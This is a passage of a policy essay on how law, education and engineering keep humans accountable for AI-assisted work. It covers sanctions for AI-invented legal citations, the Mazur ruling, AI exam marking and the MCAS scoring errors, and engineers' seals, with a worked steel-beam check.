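Suppose a junior lawyer in an American firm asks AI to draft a brief, a written argument for the court, and the draft cites a case that does not exist. The duty of competence requires the junior to find every cited case in a legal database and read it. The supervising partner must already have given staff rules for using such tools and must make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff follow them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whoever signs the brief also certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a proper basis, even if they drafted none of it.

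Model Rule 3.3, on candour to the court, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement to a court. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a brief, honestly believing it is real, has probably not broken the rule yet, but must correct the brief on learning the truth. The firm would also struggle to justify charging the client for the hours spent correcting it.

Courts have mostly punished the people who signed the court filings. In a patent case involving Lexos, the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five of Lexos's lawyers had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with invented and misrepresented authorities. The judge fined four of them a total of $12,000 and released the fifth from further sanctions, according to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026).

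Some judges are more lenient towards local counsel, the lawyer admitted to a particular court who files papers for colleagues from elsewhere. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found three lawyers in breach but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The local lawyer had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for the errors. The leniency is understandable, but if a late draft excuses the signer, firms have less reason to leave time for checking.

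Courts also cannot count on opposing lawyers to find the errors in a filing. In one case, a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania identified eight faulty authorities in a motion, while the opposing lawyers had flagged only one nonexistent quotation. Some of the authorities did not support the argument or came from the wrong jurisdiction, so confirming that a case is real is not enough. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that one of the two lawyers responsible had to pay $4,000 to a legal aid organisation, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers.

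Lawyers who respond badly when AI errors in their filings are discovered can face much heavier penalties. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar. In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, noting that he had given them the "runaround" over payment, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A sanction that ends a case also punishes the client, who may not have known that the lawyer used AI.

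Courts have begun to state in their rules that citations must be checked. UNC Law Library mentions a 2026 change to one southern state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Rule 11 already implies this requirement in federal courts. Stating it explicitly makes it harder for a lawyer to plead ignorance, but a lawyer can still sign the verification without reading it or the brief.

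England has moved in the same direction. In August 2026, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) went beyond its earlier commentary on AI and issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*. Solicitors who disregard it risk discipline. The notice draws on *Ayinde*, a 2025 case in which the High Court referred a solicitor and a barrister to their regulators over invented citations. The court thought a referral likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before it. Under the notice, supervisors may also be in breach if they fail to review a junior's work properly, and reliance on AI is no defence. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026.

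### How common invented citations are

The best-known count is in Damien Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases*, which collects court decisions about material that AI invented. It includes *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in June 2023. By late December 2025 the database held about 712 decisions, some 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had roughly tripled to 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

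These figures are not an error rate. Lawyers now use AI far more than they did in 2023, and judges have learned to look for invented cases, so the count would have risen even if briefs had become more reliable. The count also omits false citations that nobody noticed. Many of the people in the database had no lawyer, and no professional body can discipline them. Still, the growth shows that publicity and fines of a few thousand dollars have not stopped lawyers from filing work they have not read.

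### Who may conduct a case: *Mazur*

The Legal Services Act 2007 makes it a crime to conduct litigation in England and Wales without authorisation. For a few months in 2025 and 2026, it was unclear how much of this work solicitors could delegate.

The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys used another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to claim unpaid fees from Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. Peter Middleton signed the particulars of claim without a practising certificate, which led to a challenge that he was conducting litigation unlawfully (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The High Court held in September 2025 that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes the alarm among law firms, whose everyday delegation now appeared to be a criminal offence.

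The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives, whose members include many of the staff affected, won its appeal on 31 March 2026. The Act forbids unauthorised people to "carry on the conduct of litigation". According to the Court of Appeal's summary of the judgment, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, and "carry on" means directing, controlling and taking responsibility for them. An employee who performs the tasks for a solicitor is therefore not carrying on the litigation, because the solicitor is. The solicitor must supervise properly, which sometimes means approving a step before the employee takes it. For routine work, regular meetings and a check on a sample may be enough.

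The Court of Appeal also indicated that the law reserves only a small part of the work in a lawsuit. The parties broadly agreed that giving legal advice about a case, writing to the other side, gathering evidence and instructing experts probably fall outside the reserved work. Issuing the claim form to start a claim and formally serving documents fall within it. Much of the work AI does best, such as drafting letters and sorting evidence, was therefore probably never reserved, and the reserved part consists largely of formal steps, which are easy to automate.

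The ruling concerned human employees. If courts extend it to software, a solicitor could let a system issue and serve routine claims and check only a sample of them. Many of those steps would be automated decisions, but the solicitor would still legally be the person conducting the litigation. Akber Datoo, a Law Society council member who runs a legal technology company, points out that the Act does not define when software stops being the solicitor's tool and starts running the case. He compares a solicitor who only nominally reviews such a system to a fuse, which does not direct the current but burns out when something goes wrong.

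The judges left the details of supervision to regulators. The SRA then expanded its guidance from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. Under its guidance *Effective supervision*, the SRA may act if an unauthorised person makes substantive decisions about the proceedings, determines strategy, or deals with the court as if responsible for the case. These would be sensible tests for software too, but the SRA includes only a short passage on AI, in which it asks for "appropriate human review" and an authorised person with ultimate responsibility.

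A fictional case in the guidance shows why sampling matters. Six paralegals use a template to advise clients on new leases, but nobody updates it when the developer changes its standard terms. The supervising partner never samples the work, so the wrong advice continues for more than five years, and the firm is fined £15,000. An AI system could repeat a similar mistake across far more files, but a supervisor who checked a few of them might also catch it sooner, because the error would be the same each time.

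A firm with poor supervision is now more likely to face regulatory action than prosecution. Legal Futures reports that the Court of Appeal amended its ruling after the Law Society questioned how to interpret it. Under the Law Society's guidance, if a firm has a system of delegation and supervision, whether that system is adequate is now a regulatory matter.

### Garfield, a law firm built on AI

The SRA had already authorised a firm that relies on this kind of supervision, Garfield.Law, in spring 2025. The firm's software helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, up to the trial itself. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* gives the initial limit as £10,000 per debt. Claims of this size are often not worth a solicitor's fee, so many of Garfield's customers would otherwise have to write off the money.

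The SRA describes several safeguards. The software cannot propose case law, which removes the risk of invented precedents without relying on someone to catch them. It needs the client's approval before taking any step. The firm monitors claims more closely during the launch phase, and named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces. Like all regulated law firms, the firm must also carry insurance.

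The SRA concludes that Garfield "is not autonomous". That is true in the sense that the client approves each step, but clients use Garfield because they lack legal expertise. A client can confirm that a customer owes £4,000 and that it is time to sue, but it takes a solicitor to judge whether the claim form names the right company and pleads the debt properly. If a solicitor checks only some of the claims, the rest are automated decisions in terms of professional review, much like those in the later phases of Utah's prescription pilot. The stakes are lower, though, because a mishandled debt claim causes financial rather than physical harm.

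The British government now presents Garfield as a model. Its *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab*, written for a scheme that helps firms test AI services with regulators, emphasises that a regulated solicitor remains fully accountable. Garfield became a law firm and took on a law firm's duties, so unlike Doctronic in Utah, it did not need the licensing rules suspended. The Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors, welcomed the approval as a milestone but insisted on safeguards, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025). Other firms have since built AI-based services for conveyancing, the legal side of buying a home.

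### Judges

Judges exercise the power of the state over people who never chose them, and most court systems that have written rules on AI require a human judge to decide each case. These systems differ in how much preparatory work they let AI do.

| Jurisdiction | What judges may use AI for | What the rules forbid or discourage |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, Australia | Some legal research, with care | Analysing evidence, and drafting or even proofreading judgments |
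| England and Wales | Summaries and administrative work | Legal research that the judge cannot verify, and legal analysis |
| China | Finding similar cases and helping to draft documents | Replacing the judge's decision |
| Brazil | Drafting, if the judge reviews the text | Deciding without human supervision |

New South Wales is strict about automated drafting because its Supreme Court treats writing the reasons as part of reaching the decision. Judges sometimes find, while writing, that they cannot justify a conclusion they were sure of. A judge who edits a fluent machine-written draft may never discover this. But American judges have long had law clerks draft their opinions, and few people think those judges have stopped deciding cases. A clerk, however, can explain where a sentence came from and will usually have read the evidence with the case in mind.

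English judges have more freedom. Sir Colin Birss, who later wrote the *Mazur* judgment, said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the paragraph into a judgment. He already knew the subject and could tell the answer was right. The English guidance similarly accepts AI for tasks whose results the judge can check and warns against using it to find unfamiliar law. In 2025 a tax tribunal judge disclosed that he had used AI to summarise documents in a case and said the decision was his own.

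In July 2025 the United States federal courts adopted interim guidance that cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. That same month, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained errors introduced by AI. An intern had used ChatGPT in one case, and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the judges' usual checks were complete. The judges corrected the orders and tightened their procedures, and neither paid a fine. A lawyer who signs a false citation can expect a fine, but the main remedy for a judge's error is an appeal, which the losing side must pay for.

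### An arbitrator that the parties choose

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers private disputes, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. Both parties must agree to use it. At launch it handled construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The software summarises each side's claims for the parties to confirm, then assesses the evidence and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it, so a person still makes the decision.

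Consent matters because an arbitrator has no power without it. Two building companies that disagree over an invoice can decide for themselves that a quick, cheap ruling is worth some extra risk of error. A defendant in court has no say in who decides the case, so the court must justify that choice to them.

However, the parties have to know what they are agreeing to. In 2025 a consumer asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitration award in favour of the video game company Valve, alleging that the human arbitrator had relied on ChatGPT. Whether or not that is true, agreeing to accept a particular person's judgement does not mean agreeing to accept a chatbot's. The American Arbitration Association avoids this problem in its scheme by telling both sides in advance.

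Consent makes mistakes harder to correct and does not improve the human arbitrator's review. American courts generally cannot overturn an award just because the arbitrator misread the contract or the law. If the software makes such a mistake and the human arbitrator misses it, the losing party is usually bound by the award, whereas a party who lost in court could appeal.

The argument from consent is also much weaker outside commercial disputes. Millions of American consumers and employees have accepted arbitration by clicking on standard terms or signing a job contract, often without reading the clause. A company could add an AI arbitrator to the same clause, and its customers would have agreed to it only formally. A safer rule would accept only consent given after a dispute has arisen, when both sides know what they stand to lose.

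Some countries require a human arbitrator even if the parties would prefer otherwise. French law requires the arbitrator in a domestic case to be a natural person, so two French companies could not agree to appoint software alone. The main American statute, the Federal Arbitration Act, has no such explicit requirement.

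## Teaching, grading and discipline in education

Teachers' codes and professional bodies do little to reserve decisions for teachers. The 1975 code of ethics of the National Education Association (NEA), the largest American teachers' union, bars members from assisting a "noneducator in the unauthorized practice of teaching". This clause has little effect because teaching without a licence is rarely an offence. The rest of the code mostly concerns conduct, such as keeping students' confidences. In England, the government abolished the profession's own regulator, the General Teaching Council, in 2012 and moved its disciplinary work to the education department.

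Employers, exam regulators and legislatures set most of the rules on AI. Teachers' organisations have published their own positions, but these don't bind a school or university that hasn't agreed to them. The National Education Association's 2024 policy opposes basing high-stakes decisions, such as a student's placement or discipline, on AI-generated data alone. The American Federation of Teachers wants educators to make educational decisions, though it also runs an AI training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Education International, a worldwide federation of teachers' unions, wants technology to assist teachers, not replace them. In 2025 the American Association of University Professors asked for academics to have a say in choosing AI tools and a right to opt out. About seven in ten of the members it surveyed said that administrators led such decisions with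 little meaningful input from staff.

### Marking a high-stakes exam

Ofqual, England's independent exam regulator, told exam boards in September 2023 that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that AI marks could also be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes the definition behind the rule, in which an assessor is "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". AI may still check human examiners' marks. Computers may also mark alone when humans have fixed the marking scheme in advance, because Ofqual does not count that as AI. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 but kept the same regulatory approach, according to the British Association of Teachers of the Deaf's notice *Update to Ofqual's approach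 to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

The rule does not settle how much a human must do beyond approving the marks that AI proposes, and *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, treats this as an open question. AI saves little time if a human marks every answer again, but if humans only monitor the statistics, no human has judged the individual student's work.

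Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) described AI in January as "nowhere near ready" for high-stakes marking. That assessment may soon be out of date, but better models would help less with the problem of appeals. A student in England can ask for a review, but the reviewer may correct only marking errors, not replace one reasonable opinion with another. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether the first marker's judgement was reasonable. When AI has produced the mark, the explanation it gives may not be the real reason, and some systems can give the same answer different marks on different runs. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reported that Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told members of Parliament that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI were the primary marker. Exam boards could instead have a human re-mark every appealed paper,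 but students would then have a reason to appeal whenever they hoped a human would be more generous.

Some American states already automate essay marking. In Massachusetts, software scores the state test essays of pupils in grades 3 to 8, roughly ages 8 to 14, and humans rescore 10 per cent as a check. Grade 10 essays get one machine score and one human score, according to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. In New Jersey, machines alone scored about 90 per cent of essays on the main state tests in one recent year, according to ClassCloud, an education company's newsletter. State education departments and their testing contractors made these arrangements, and no teachers' code prevented them. The stakes for pupils are usually lower than in England's school-leaving exams, because states use many of these tests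 mainly to judge schools.

### The Massachusetts errors

In July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some MCAS scores did not fit the pupils' essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, described three of the scores in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025). One was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six. According to ClassCloud, she then read nearly 1,000 essays and found that the software had taken points off pupils who quoted the passage without quotation marks.

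The district alerted the state, whose contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state blamed a temporary technical fault and said it had resolved it by early August, before families usually receive full reports. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores. The state described this as one or two students in each of 145 districts, but its own totals average nearly ten essays per district.

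If the 10 per cent of essays that humans rescored were a random sample, they would have included about 140 of the faulty ones, which should have given some warning. Instead, the problem was noticed when a teacher compared essays with their scores. The state could correct the scores in time because it shows districts preliminary results and lets them report discrepancies. Without that step, the faulty scores might well have reached families.

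Errors also happen without AI scoring. In Texas, an annual review raised the scores on about 1.7 per cent of more than 1.6 million exams, and an official told The Texas Tribune that the state's automated scoring engine had graded none of those responses. England's worst recent grading failure came in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled exams and Ofqual used a statistical formula to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. The formula lowered about 39 per cent of A-level grades and tended to favour private schools, because it relied more on teachers' own grades in small classes. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula and let students keep their teachers' grades if these were higher.

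### The case for automated marking

Crocker-Roberge still thinks that AI could help schools plan by getting results to them faster. Automated marking could also make results more consistent, because human examiners disagree more than many students realise. Ofqual research from 2018 estimated that 96 per cent of candidates for one mathematics qualification receive the grade that senior examiners would have given them, compared with only 52 per cent for one in English language and literature. Most of the others would have been one grade out.

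The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that human markers get tired and that their standards drift. It describes one project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91 per cent of the time, across tens of thousands of responses. The system referred answers to a human when its confidence in a mark was low. The association, whose members include technology companies, gives neither the subject nor the size of the disagreements. Its figure is for marks on single responses, so it cannot be compared with Ofqual's figures for whole grades.

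Massachusetts also had encouraging results before it relied on software to score essays. A first pilot found very high agreement between the software and expert scorers, and the state then rescored close to 400,000 responses from its 2018 tests, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Analyzing the Use of Automated Scoring on Next-Generation MCAS Essays* (2019). But such trials measure how well a system marks when it works properly, and cannot rule out a technical fault years later.

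Williamson argues that agreement with human markers is also an incomplete test. A system trained on human marks can agree with the markers because it has copied their prejudices. It may also reward features that merely tend to accompany good answers, such as length, and teachers would soon coach students to supply them. If exam boards employed far fewer examiners, they could eventually run short of people able to check the machine. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for automated marking under the right conditions, but wants separate evidence for each qualification. That seems better than a general verdict on AI, since marking a short answer in science differs greatly from judging an essay on *Hamlet*.

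### Marking classwork

School policy usually determines what AI may do with ordinary homework, and many schools leave this to the teacher. The 2025 training materials from England's Department for Education accept AI for low-stakes marking, such as quizzes and homework, as long as teachers check the results. Officially, then, AI only supports the teacher's decision, but nobody outside the school is likely to find out if the teacher skips the check.

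Ofqual's ban on AI as sole marker covers work that a school or college marks itself if the mark counts towards a regulated qualification. NCFE, which awards vocational qualifications, says in *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* that assessors may use AI but must review its output critically and remain accountable for the final mark. A college tutor could therefore let software mark a practice quiz but would have to judge the final portfolio personally.

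AI could save teachers a lot of time. In a 2025 Gallup survey, American teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them almost six hours a week across all their tasks, though the survey did not time them. In the D'Amore-McKim School of Business' *AI meets the grade*, a lecturer who piloted an AI grader wondered whether mechanical grading would mean spending less time thinking about students' struggles or would free more time for mentoring. The question matters more for classwork than for exams because, unlike an examiner, who never meets the candidates, a teacher who reads thirty essays learns what the class has misunderstood and can teach it again.

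Universities generally leave marking to academics' judgement. One set of principles published by Times Higher Education lets assessors choose whether to use AI, holds them responsible for the mark and does not let students challenge their academic judgement. Many universities have long barred such challenges, because a student should not get a better grade merely by arguing with an expert. But if a lecturer copies the AI's mark without reading the essay, the rule protects a judgement that no academic has made. A university that allows AI marking should let students challenge a mark on the ground that nobody read the work.

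### Accusing a student of cheating

AI detectors estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. They cannot prove it, because people sometimes write in patterns the software associates with AI. In a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of English essays by non-native speakers. Detectors have changed since then, but even a low error rate produces many false accusations. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023, after calculating that a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before.

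In England, schools report suspected cheating in qualifications to the exam board, which decides the case. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises the boards to treat detection tools as "sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants" and to consider the risk of false positives. The note creates no new requirements, but binding rules already require the boards to investigate malpractice. Bauckham warned in Tes' *Ofqual* (2026) that students who use AI for coursework without disclosing it could lose an entire A-level or GCSE.

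Most accusations over classwork go through the school's or university's own disciplinary procedure. American public schools must tell students what they are accused of and hear their side before suspending them. This constitutional rule does not apply every time a student loses marks, and it sets no standard for detectors. The California State Student Association complained in February 2026 that unreliable detectors had led to false accusations, according to *SB 928* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's analysis of a bill on university staff.

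A teacher in Hingham, Massachusetts, made sounder use of a detector. After Turnitin flagged a history project, the teacher found from the document's revision history that the student had spent about 52 minutes in it, compared with seven to nine hours for classmates. The project also cited books that did not exist. In November 2024 a federal judge refused to order the school to raise the student's grade. The school could have defended its decision without the detector, which is a reasonable test for any such accusation.

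### The teacher of record

A university course normally has an instructor of record, who is officially responsible for teaching it and awarding the grades. California's AB 2370, passed in 2024, requires the instructor of record at the state's community colleges to be "a person who meets the minimum qualifications". An early version of the bill, in the California Legislature's *AB2370* (2024), would have banned AI from replacing staff in teaching and in regular interaction with students, and allowed it only as a "peripheral tool" for uses such as assessment and tutoring. Legislators removed this passage. The final law does not restrict AI in grading or tutoring, according to Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI*.

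A college could therefore comply by naming one qualified person as instructor for hundreds of students taught by software. A federal funding rule is stricter. To count as distance education for student aid, an online course must include regular and substantive interaction between students and qualified instructors. A college that relied on software alone could lose much of that aid.

California has since extended its law. SB 241 in 2025 required community college librarians, counsellors and certain other staff to be people. SB 928, which the governor signed on 27 August 2026, does the same for teaching and other academic staff at California State University. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026), explicitly lets employees use AI tools to assist in their work and in services to students. No one in either chamber voted against the bill, and the Assembly committee had no opposition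 on file. KALW's *New bill would halt AI from replacing Cal State professors* (2026) found few examples of the university trying to replace academics with AI. The bill's author was responding partly to a $17 million contract for ChatGPT that the university signed without the academics' consent. The university has since extended the contract for three years at $13 million a year. The law protects academic posts but doesn't give academics a say over such contracts.

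Laws on who may be an instructor of record do not apply to most schools where pupils are taught by software. Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, has pupils study academic subjects on adaptive software for about two hours a day. Adults called guides motivate them and run workshops but do not give conventional lessons. In Texas, where the chain began, a private school needs no state approval to teach this way.

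Schools that use this model need a regulator's permission to receive public money. Unbound Academy, which uses the same approach, applied in several states to open charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately run. Arizona's charter board approved an online school by four votes to three in December 2024. Arizona does not require charter school teachers to hold a state teaching certificate. Pennsylvania's education department rejected an application the following month, calling the AI teaching model untested and saying the application did not show how the school would meet the state's academic standards. The school could answer both objections with better evidence, without putting a teacher back in charge of lessons.

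Alpha says its pupils learn about twice as fast as others, but that claim is based on its own analysis of test scores. Many of its families pay $40,000 a year or more, and their children might do well in almost any school. Unbound's Arizona school charges no tuition, so its results should be more informative, although families who choose an online school are not typical either.

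## Engineering approval and the professional seal

American engineers who design bridges and public buildings face a stricter rule on approval than doctors, lawyers or teachers. They can approve only work they have directed, so carefully reviewing the finished drawings is not enough. The rule would restrict the use of AI considerably if it applied to all engineers, but most engineers in manufacturing do not need a licence, and hardly anyone needs one to write software.

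### What the seal certifies

A seal is a stamp or digital image with an engineer's name, licence number and state. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the American licensing boards, publishes model texts that states can adopt or change. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2023), engineers must sign and seal final drawings, specifications and calculations before presenting them to a client or public agency. By doing so, they certify that they did the work themselves or had responsible charge of it. Drafts prominently marked as preliminary need no seal.

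NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work. The Model Rules break this into four conditions, and the engineer must document that the work met all of them:

- The client brought the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm.
- The engineer supervised the preparation of the documents and contributed before they were complete.
- The engineer reviewed the final documents.
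- The engineer had the authority to make any necessary changes, and made them.

An engineer who seals other people's work without meeting these conditions, a practice usually called plan stamping, can lose their licence even if the design is sound. For example, an unlicensed designer draws a warehouse and pays an engineer a small fee to stamp the drawings. The engineer may read them closely and find nothing wrong, but finished drawings do not show everything behind the design, such as whether the designer used an old soil report or forgot that snow drifts against a parapet. Building officials rarely repeat the calculations, so they depend on the engineer to have checked these things.

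An engineer can lawfully take over another engineer's design, for instance when the original engineer is no longer available. Under the NCEES rule, the successor must put together a complete design file, with their own calculations and building code research, and can reuse only the drafting. An engineer who receives a finished design from AI could reasonably do the same, though NCEES did not write the rule for that case and the engineer would save little except drafting time.

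The Model Law defines the seal only as "a symbol, image, or list of information". NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) propose adding that the seal represents that the engineer "is in responsible control of the sealed document". Under NCEES's procedure, such a change needs another vote the following year before it enters the Model Law, and states would then have to adopt it.

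### The ethics board's case on AI-assisted design

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes opinions on hypothetical cases. The opinions have no legal force. Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor has retired and no longer checks A's drafts. A client asks for a report on a groundwater contaminant and for plans to modify the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A uses AI to draft both.

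Engineer A checked the AI-drafted report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for copied phrases. The ethics board accepted this use of AI because A knew the subject and had reviewed the draft much as one would review an intern's. But it faulted A for leaving out necessary technical citations and for entering the client's private information into the software without permission. The board reasoned that because the software was open source, using it amounted to putting the information in the public domain. That does not follow, since an engineer can run open-source software on an office computer without sending the data to anyone.

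Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required. The board held that using AI to draft plans was not unethical in itself, but that A had failed to keep responsible charge. It relied on the society's definition, which excludes reviewing documents "after preparation without involvement in the design and development process". A thorough review would probably have caught the missing safety features, but it still would not have met this definition. The board expects engineers to set the constraints before the software starts, challenge what it proposes and understand the result before accepting it.

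The comparison with an intern is imperfect. A supervisor learns over months what an intern tends to get wrong, and can ask the intern why they put a valve in a particular place. AI can also answer but, as with exam marks, the reason it gives may not be the real one. The board acknowledged that AI cannot replicate critical discussion and mentorship, yet it recommended supervising AI like an intern.

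The board was also inconsistent about disclosure. It concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, but earlier in the same opinion it said that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work. The conclusion fits better with how engineers treat other software. In a 1990 case, the board allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design, provided the work was under their direction and control.

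In a 1998 case on competence, an engineer bought a design program on CD-ROM after an advertisement promised, "never designed a highway before? No problem." The engineer then began offering design services in a field where they had no experience, and the board found this unethical. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who uses AI to take on unfamiliar work, because they would not know which of the AI's results to question.

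### What the licensing boards ask for

American licensing boards have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. In 2024 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors advised that AI is a tool and that the board's rules do not directly ban it. In a position statement adopted in 2025, the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying tells engineers to make "independent checks" of AI's output before using it and to document the methods, data and assumptions behind it. The council also urges licensing boards to write rules specifically for AI.

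Few engineers are strictly bound by that statement. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors shared it with the state's engineers in January in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. The board said it shared the statement because engineers and surveyors nationwide were increasingly using AI to generate plans and technical analyses.

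The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors goes further. Its guidelines on AI, approved in July 2025, require engineers to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". An engineer who could reproduce the output but never does would meet that requirement, though the guidelines separately call for regular validation. Engineers must also verify the data they give the software and keep records of inputs, outputs and checks.

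Britain has no general equivalent of the seal. McArdle and Benz found in late 2025 that the Institution of Civil Engineers' publications on AI were about innovation rather than accountability. Since 2023, building regulations in England have required anyone who designs building work to be competent, whatever their title, but this is a much looser test than requiring them to have directed the design.

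### Checking a beam

Suppose AI software sizes a steel floor beam that spans 8 m between the centres of its supports. The beam is simply supported, meaning it rests on a support at each end and can rotate freely there. It carries 20 kilonewtons (kN) per metre, including its own weight and the building code's safety factors. One kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kg. The software proposes a section with a bending capacity of 150 kN·m.

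An engineer can check this in about a minute. The total load is 20 × 8 = 160 kN, so each support carries 80 kN. The bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam, is greatest at midspan. The support pushes up with 80 kN at a distance of 4 m, which contributes 320 kN·m. The load on that half of the beam is also 80 kN, and it pushes down at an average distance of 2 m, which takes away 160 kN·m. That leaves 160 kN·m. The standard formula, in which w is the load per metre and L is the span, gives the same answer:

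M = wL²/8 = 20 × 8² / 8 = 160 kN·m

The section can resist only 150 kN·m, so it fails the check. The beam probably wouldn't collapse, because the load already includes safety factors, but it lacks the margin the code requires, so the engineer should not seal the design.

An engineer who only read the output might well have approved it. The section is a believable size for an 8 m span, and 150 kN·m is in the right range. Experience would help an engineer spot a capacity of 15 or 1,500 kN·m, but the shortfall here is about 6 per cent, which is too small to notice without calculating.

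Even checking the software's arithmetic line by line might not reveal an error. Suppose the supports are 300 mm wide and the software measured the span between their inner faces, as 7.7 m. The formula then gives about 148 kN·m, and a section with 150 kN·m of capacity passes. Every line of the calculation is correct except the span, and the engineer will find that error only by checking the drawings.

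An independent checker therefore needs to establish the inputs separately as well as redo the arithmetic. If the software had left out partitions weighing 2 kN/m, the true moment would be 22 × 8² / 8 = 176 kN·m. A section with a capacity of 165 kN·m would pass a hand check that used the software's load, but would be too weak. Asking a second AI system to check the first has the same weakness if both use the same wrong inputs.

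A beam that passes in bending can still sag too much or buckle sideways, so it needs other checks. Even if every check is correct, the engineer is in responsible charge only if they also directed the choices that came before the calculation, such as where the beam goes and what the floor has to carry.

### When nobody can check the model by hand

Long before AI, engineers relied on calculations they could not do by hand. Finite element programs divide a structure into thousands of small pieces and solve the equations for all of them together. The results can be badly wrong. In 1991 the concrete base of the Sleipner A oil platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during a test, because the analysis had underestimated the shear stress in some of its walls by 47 per cent. The program had solved its equations, but the engineers had divided those walls into pieces too large to give an accurate result.

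Engineers check these programs indirectly, by confirming that the forces at the supports add up to the total load, comparing the result with a simplified hand calculation, or running the problem through a different program. The programs use published equations, so two of them should agree. After the Sleipner accident, a more careful analysis predicted that the walls would fail at a depth of 62 m, close to the actual depth of 65 m.

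Whether similar checks work for AI depends on the task. If AI proposes an odd-looking roof truss, the engineer can analyse the truss with conventional software without knowing how the AI arrived at it. Checking is harder when AI replaces the analysis, for instance by predicting the wind forces on a tower from patterns in earlier simulations. To check that prediction, the engineer would have to run the simulation or wind tunnel test that the AI was meant to replace. The engineer could instead test the AI on a sample of towers, but the tower in question may be unlike any of them.

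Under North Carolina's guidelines, an engineer could use the wind prediction only if they could get the result without AI. This requirement gives up some of the savings but keeps the engineer in real control. If a board dropped it, the engineer could no longer explain why the design works, though they would still decide what to ask the software, how much spare strength to add and what to monitor after construction. Those are serious decisions, similar to the ones engineers already make when they rely on a laboratory's test results.

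The Alabama Administrative Code defines responsible charge as direct control, personal supervision and legal responsibility. An engineer who cannot test a program's output has lost much of that control but is still fully legally responsible. Datoo compares a solicitor in the same position to a fuse.

### Engineers who need no licence

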